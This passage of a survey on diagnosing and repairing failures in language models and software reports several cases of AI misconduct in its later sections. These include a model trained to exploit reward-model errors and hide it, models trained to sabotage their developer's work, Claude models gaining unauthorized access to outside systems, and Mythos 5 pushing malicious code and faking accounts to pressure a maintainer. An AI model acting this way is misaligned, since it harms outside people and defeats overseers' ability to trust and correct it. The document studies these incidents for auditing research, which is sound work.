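The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

If restoring one place raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.462, the effect is 0.461/0.922 = 0.5. Places with a large effect supposedly contain information about the fact. Hase and colleagues restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, because earlier research had linked those layers to factual knowledge.

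"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. It then edited them with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J because average tracing results pointed to the early layers. But for many individual facts, the tracing effect was largest in other layers, such as 1–3 or 16–20.

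Edits did not work best in the layers with a large tracing effect for the fact being edited, as they should have if tracing showed where to edit. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

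Part of the reason is that ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. A successful edit at the located layer does not confirm the localization, because an edit at another layer would probably have succeeded too.

Hase and colleagues also designed edits that resembled the tracing experiment more closely. One had to make the model give the correct answer despite the noise. The tracing results were then somewhat related to whether the edit succeeded, but always choosing an early or middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. Tracing may correctly identify where the model stores the information, but an edit elsewhere can override it.

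#### Whether the old answer comes back

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) applied a harder test. They edited facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as which sport an athlete plays. They checked whether the old answer came back in multiple-choice questions, or after they retrained the model on half of the original facts and asked about the other half.

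The researchers compared two kinds of localization. The first, which includes causal tracing and attribution patching, looks for components that affect the final answer. The second looks for the layers where the model retrieves the fact. To find where the model retrieves an athlete's sport, they trained classifiers to read the sport from the activations after each layer. They chose the MLP layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly, because information about the sport seemed to enter there.

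Guo and colleagues found that editing the retrieval layers made the new answers more robust and the old facts harder to recover, with less damage to the model's general abilities. Edits based on the final answer often did no better than training the whole model, and sometimes did worse. The researchers also tested random sets of MLP layers, so the advantage does not seem to come simply from choosing MLPs.

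This result is compatible with that of Hase and colleagues. Editing any one of many places can change the model's output, but removing the old information may require changing the part that retrieves it. In the refund case, editing the components that write the payment could make the agent pay 60 euros while still telling the customer that she is owed 80.

#### Parts that move during training

A localization can also go out of date while someone is repairing the model. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B through fine-tuning. They measured how much each connection's effect on the output had changed since the start and summed these changes. The circuits changed substantially, even for a task the model already got right more than 85% of the time. Attention components changed much more than MLPs.

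This matters for methods that locate a circuit first and then train only the components in it. If unrestricted training would have moved the behaviour to other components, freezing those components could hinder training. Chen and colleagues conclude that such methods seem to work mainly because researchers test them on factual knowledge, which depends more on the relatively stable MLPs. The edits that Guo and colleagues found most robust also targeted factual knowledge in MLPs.

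The circuit may have moved less than it appears. Circuits vary with the sample of prompts used to find them, and in this study the attention parts varied more between samples than the MLP parts did, so some of the measured change may be noise. A circuit that moves when the whole model can change may still adapt well enough in place when the rest of the model is frozen. Finding out would require comparing the repaired models.

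### Giving a repair program the right place

For ordinary code, the most direct experiment is to run a repair program on the same bugs with and without the location of the fault. Suppose it fixes 30 of 100 bugs without the location and 45 with it. Perfect localization would then add 15 repairs, but 55 bugs would remain unfixed even with the location given. If the two results were almost the same, better localization would help very little.

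The experiment should also give the program a wrong location as a hint. Any hint might lead the program to work more carefully on one piece of code, so only a comparison with a wrong hint shows that the right location matters. The correct location usually comes from a programmer's fix, so it can also reveal more than a diagnosis would. If the fix only added a check, pointing to where the check belongs already suggests that something is missing there.

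*DoVer* includes a small example of a repair to an agent's software. After studying the inconclusive cases, the researchers gave the web-browsing agent a tool for jumping to the bottom of a page and improved its handling of PDF files. With these changes, edited instructions solved three of the inconclusive cases. The researchers did not report whether the software changes would have been enough without the edited instructions, so the result shows only that the two worked together.

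A change may also make a program pass its tests without fixing the underlying fault. For instance, someone could patch the shop's search tool by adding a line that returns the current refund policy whenever a search contains the word "refund". All ten tests would pass, but the tool would still put an outdated shipping policy first.

### When a repair confirms the diagnosis

A successful repair is stronger evidence about the location of a failure when changes elsewhere would rarely have worked. In ReplayRCA, corrections at the step that most other models chose had a causal repair of 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 for corrections at other steps. In GPT-J, the difference between layers was much smaller, except for the last layer. Filtering training data gives clearer evidence about location when removing the same number of random examples changes almost nothing, as in the study of bad career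 advice. For programs that train neural networks, Humbatova and colleagues found dozens of alternative repairs for a single fault, so the success of one would be weak evidence that the others were wrong.

The repair also must not supply the answer, as the hints in Chu and colleagues' experiments could. Changing 80 to 60 just before the payment could produce a perfect causal repair of 100 points without testing any diagnosis. Making the agent read the current policy is a better test because the agent still has to work out the amount.

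A system may give an accepted answer without having done the task properly. In one of the runs that Luan and colleagues studied, the agents were asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but they could not find the necessary weather records. In a rerun without advice, they correctly answered 30% but admitted that they had relied on general historical patterns. The benchmark counted this as a repair, although the agents still had no way to get the records. In the reruns with advice from two different methods, the agents reported that they could not determine the rate, which was more honest but counted as a failure.

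Testing the repair on new cases helps to separate these possibilities. If the agent overpaid because it does not check dates, adding a date check should also prevent overpayments to other customers under other policies. The engineer should also test refunds that the agent already handled correctly, since a check that makes it stop and ask for help every time would prevent overpayments too. Canale and Soulis included such a control by showing their supervising models 25 runs that were going to succeed. GPT-6 Luna intervened in eight of them, more than any other supervisor, but this hardly changed the success rate because the agent could usually finish its work after the interruption. An unnecessary change to a training set or a model's weights may be harder to notice, because it affects every later answer.

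## User studies and incident reports

Even when a fault has been located accurately, the person repairing it has to understand what is wrong. An engineer may learn that the fault is probably on line 212 of the search tool, look at that line, and see nothing wrong. Researchers have tested whether such hints are useful by timing programmers on real debugging tasks with and without the hints.

### Students with a ranked list

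Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, tested graduate students in software engineering, who had up to 30 minutes for each of two bugs. One bug, in a Tetris game of about 2,400 lines, made a square block rise instead of turning in place. The other made NanoXML, a library of about 4,400 lines for reading XML files, misread a tag's name and reject a valid file.

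The tool under test showed a list of lines ranked by Tarantula's suspiciousness score, and clicking an entry opened the code. In the main experiment, with 24 students, one group had the list for Tetris and only an ordinary debugger for NanoXML, and the other had the reverse. The table gives average completion times in minutes and seconds.

| Task | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
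| Tetris | 12:42 | 14:14 |
| Tetris, only the ten students who finished both tasks | 8:51 | 14:28 |
| NanoXML | 20:16 | 22:30 |

Only the difference in the middle row was statistically significant. Parnin and Orso chose these ten stronger students after looking at the results, which weakens the finding. However, an earlier trial with 34 other students also found a significant benefit on Tetris.

The researchers had expected the list to help most on the harder task, NanoXML, but found no evidence of this, possibly because NanoXML stopped with a stack trace. Unlike the Tetris bug, this gave students without the list a place to start.

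The researchers gave ten more students the ranked list of lines for both tasks and altered it for five of them, to test whether the position of the faulty line mattered. Moving the Tetris fault down from 7th to 35th place made no significant difference, and neither did moving the NanoXML fault up from 83rd to 16th. This is weak evidence that rank is unimportant, because comparing two groups of five can detect only a very large effect. Four of the five students with the lowered Tetris fault also found another route to it, through a line in third place that belonged to the same function.

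The students' behaviour is more informative than their times. An EXAM score treats debugging as reading down a list until the faulty line appears, but 37% of the students' moves skipped at least one entry, and the students changed direction about ten times on average. They also didn't always recognize the fault when they saw it. Of the ten students in the main experiment who clicked on the faulty line, only one then stopped using the list. The other nine kept using it for ten more minutes on average. Seeing the line did not end their work, though they may have spent some of that time checking a correct suspicion.

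Many evaluations still rely on simplifying assumptions. *Evaluating the Impact of Experimental Assumptions in Automated Fault Localization* (2023) lists three common ones: that the place of the fix is the root cause, that a fault lies in a single statement, and that the number of statements read before the first faulty one measures a programmer's effort. Researchers made at least one of these assumptions without considering its effects in 55% of the experiments the paper surveyed.

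The list may have had a benefit that completion times do not measure. The Tetris fault was a wrong number of possible orientations for the square. Several students without the list left that number alone and made the symptom disappear by changing the code that calculates rotations. None of the students who used the list to fix the bug did this. This was only one bug, but it suggests that a localization can direct people to the origin of a failure when they would otherwise settle for any change that removes the symptom.

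### Professionals with a better list

Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016), in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, objected that Parnin and Orso had studied only students, two bugs in small programs, and an old tool. They recruited 36 professional programmers with three to four years of experience from two outsourcing companies in China. The 16 bugs came from four Defects4J projects of 22,000 to 96,000 lines. Each programmer had about three hours for four bugs, with a failing test and all the passing tests but no written description of the problem.

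The researchers simulated the localization tool. They put the lines that the tests had run in random order, then moved the faulty lines into the first five places to make an "accurate" list, or into places six to ten to make a "mediocre" one. The programmers saw only the first ten lines and did not know which kind of list they had.

| List | Bugs fixed | Average time per successful fix |
|---|---|---|
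| Accurate | 47 of 48 | 11.4 minutes |
| Mediocre | 45 of 48 | 16.4 minutes |
| None | 37 of 48 | 26.5 minutes |

All the differences in time were statistically significant, but the reported certainty is too high. For the accurate list against no list, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁰, which is smaller than this kind of test can produce from 12 people in each group. The test must have counted every fix separately, although one person could make up to four. But the average times probably understate the benefit, because they leave out failed attempts, most of which came from the group without a list.

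One bug shows how a list can help. A mathematical function divided a whole number by 2 and lost the fraction. All three programmers with the accurate list fixed it, in 7 to 16 minutes. None of the three without a list fixed it. One of them correctly suspected a loss of precision but could not tell which of the many calculations caused it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Parnin and Orso's experiments, the NanoXML fault ranked 83rd or 16th, and a programmer who gives up after ten lines reaches it in neither case. Xia and colleagues described the move from 83rd to 16th as a change from very bad to bad. The Tetris fault originally ranked 7th, where a mediocre list might have put it. The ten stronger students were 39% faster on Tetris with the list, and the professionals with the mediocre list were 38% faster than those with none. The match is partly luck, and the gain for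 all the students who finished Tetris was only 11%. Still, both studies' results fit the view that a list helps when the fault is near the top and does little otherwise.

Xia and colleagues also dispute a study by Xie and colleagues in which localization slightly weakened students' ability to find faults. Xie and colleagues planted bugs in programs of 17 to 500 lines. A programmer can simply read a program of that size, so the results are weak evidence about larger programs.

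### How accurate a list has to be

*Practitioners' expectations on automated fault localization* (Kochhar, Xia and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 386 software practitioners in more than 30 countries. Xia and colleagues cite the survey as showing that about 74% would call a tool successful if it put the faulty part in the first five places on its list. The professionals in the experiment behaved much as these answers would suggest. Of the 24 who had a list, 18 checked the first five lines in order, and only 8 continued in order to the sixth.

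Ribeiro, de Araujo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating data-flow coverage in spectrum-based fault localization*, tested rankings on 163 real faults, most of them from the same four projects. Their best approach recorded where a program sets each value and where it later uses that value, then scored these pairs with the Ochiai formula. A programmer would reach a quarter of the faults within the first 9 lines and half within the first 25. With the usual record of which lines ran, the programmer would have to inspect 14 more lines to reach as many faults. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that practitioners should learn to inspect 10 to 25 lines, but the professionals' habits suggest that this would be hard to achieve.

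Xia and colleagues' lists were never wrong, so their experiment cannot show what a misleading list costs. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much it would matter. In the comparison of 357 Java faults, Ochiai put a faulty line in the first ten places 44% of the time. Suppose a correct list cuts the time for a fix from 26.5 minutes to about 14, halfway between the results for the accurate and mediocre lists. The average saving per bug, before counting wrong lists, is

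0.44 · (26.5 − 14) = 5.5 minutes

The other 56% of lists would cancel this saving if each wasted about ten minutes. Checking ten irrelevant lines could take less than that, but a programmer who trusts the list and pursues a wrong idea could lose more. The saving would also be smaller if programmers overlooked correct lines, as some of Parnin and Orso's students did.

The benchmark tests that the professionals used may also have made their work easier, because programmers often write such tests when they already know the fix. Just, Parnin and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair*, found that automatic repair programs took longer and produced fewer correct fixes when the tests came from users instead of developers. People may also find bugs harder to fix with users' tests.

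A tool can help programmers by giving them more information, as well as by ranking lines more accurately. Parnin and Orso's students wanted to see the values of variables, the tests connected with each line, and some reason for its place on the list. Parnin and Orso describe an earlier tool, Whyline, that comes closer to this. Its user can click on a shape on the screen, ask why it is blue, see the statements responsible, and ask further questions about those statements. In a study with 20 people and two real bugs in a program of 150,000 lines, people using Whyline finished twice as fast as those using a traditional debugger.

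For the refund agent, the equivalent would be showing the engineer the old date in the agent's input at step 5, not just telling her "step 5". An explanation may matter even more when something is missing, as the date check was. The professionals in Xia and colleagues' study took longer over bugs that required new code than over those that required changing existing code.

### Looking for a hidden objective

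An investigator may have no failure to start from, because a language model may answer normally in every test while pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked four teams to investigate such a model.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit systematic errors in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. A reward model scores answers during training, as a substitute for human judgement. If a reward model scored long answers too highly, a model with this objective would write long answers whether or not they helped the user. An investigator who saw only the long answers might attribute them to a habit picked up from the training text, when the model was writing them to get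 a high score.

This tests people and their tools together on a planted fault. However, the correct answer describes what the model pursues, so a team could get it right without naming any training example or internal component. Repairing the model would still require finding a part to change.

The format also makes tools hard to compare. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people cannot play the same game twice, because they already know the answer, and that auditors differ in skill. With only four teams, the result alone would not show whether one did better because of its tools or its members. Sheshadri and colleagues have released a copy of the model and its training data, so other researchers can repeat the test with new investigators.

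In a later game, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code. The models did this when Anthropic's staff used them but generally not elsewhere. The researchers did not train them to hide the sabotage, so an audit that missed them would have a serious weakness, and even an audit that found them might miss a model that conceals what it is doing.

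### Four intrusions during security tests

A real incident has no planted answer to check a diagnosis against. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during security tests that the same outside partner had built. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

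The configuration error passes the but-for test without any experiment, since a model with no connection could not have reached those systems. Anthropic also faulted the models, judging that they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. So there were at least two things to fix, the connection and the way the models responded to evidence that they had left the simulation.

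Closing the connection would prevent the same accident, but it would leave the models' behaviour unchanged. That behaviour is harder to assess than the configuration error, because someone has to decide what a model should have concluded when it saw signs that a system was real after it had been told otherwise. The configuration error does not explain why the models gave those signs so little weight.

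Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of model runs, and found three of the four incidents. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered those runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They included the fourth incident, which occurred in January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases but no others of similar or greater severity.

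This is a thorough search, but finding four known cases again is limited evidence that it would find unknown ones. A search that detected only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known cases may also have been easier to find, since Anthropic had already noticed them.

### Replaying a testing incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes its technical report, which records 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two security challenges. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 included such actions.

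AISI (2026) reports that in the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

Several conditions may have contributed. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the security safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases. AISI also blamed its own test design, according to the news site Cyber Daily. An error in the setup had left the tasks without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. AISI also hadn't told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction.

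The model needed internet access to affect anyone outside the test. To find out how much the other conditions mattered, AISI could rerun the challenge with a working solution, or with an explicit rule against manipulation, and count how often the model still attacks.

#### Testing the model's own explanation

Another explanation, found in the model's written reasoning, was that it believed the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. A person or language model judging the log might well have named this belief as the cause. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by running the model in simulated copies of the original test.

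Mythos 5 again often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. If this belief caused the attacks, telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test should have made them less frequent, but AISI found that it did not. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

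This is much better evidence than the log alone, and it counts against the model's own explanation. But the researchers could change only what they told the model, and it may not have believed them. When they said the target was real, the model may have taken that as part of the simulation, which would have been correct in the replay. The direct question has a similar weakness, because asking about harm may lead a model to consider it when it otherwise would not.

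In its first public account, AISI said it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed the situation was a fictional test. The evidence at that point was mixed. The replays show how the model tends to behave in copies of the test, so they cannot establish what led to each decision in July. They also do not identify a training example or internal component that produces the tendency.

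However this is settled, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This seems right, since a model that reaches that conclusion on poor grounds in a test could do the same outside one.

#### Why newer models did better

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about why the newer models attacked less. The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested.

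Comparing one model with its successor cannot show which of these explanations is right, because the two models differ in many ways. A better experiment would reduce a single model's awareness that it is being tested and change nothing else, perhaps by steering its activations. If the model then attacked more often, awareness would explain at least part of its good behaviour, and its test results would be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

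The organizations that write such reports also have a stake in what they conclude. Better training is a welcome explanation for a company that sells the models. An institute whose own test went wrong might prefer to stress the model's part in it. In this case, each also published a conclusion unwelcome to itself. AISI criticized its test design, and Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Two separate investigations of one incident are also more useful than one, because readers can see from their disagreement which conclusion is still uncertain.

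Incident reports are also a selected sample, because they cover only failures that somebody noticed and chose to publish. A dramatic failure is more likely to be noticed than a less obvious one, such as an 80-euro refund. After the incident, AISI searched about 40,000 of its older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews. Even a complete search of tests would not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, and AISI said its test conditions did not reflect how Mythos 5 is used commercially.

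Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 runs, and comparing these with the other nine could help to explain the misconduct. If all 43 runs had the same internet access, unsolvable tasks and missing instruction, these conditions together did not guarantee an attack, though they may have made one much more likely. To explain why only nine runs went wrong, AISI would have to find the step at which they began to differ from the rest, then replay the runs from there.
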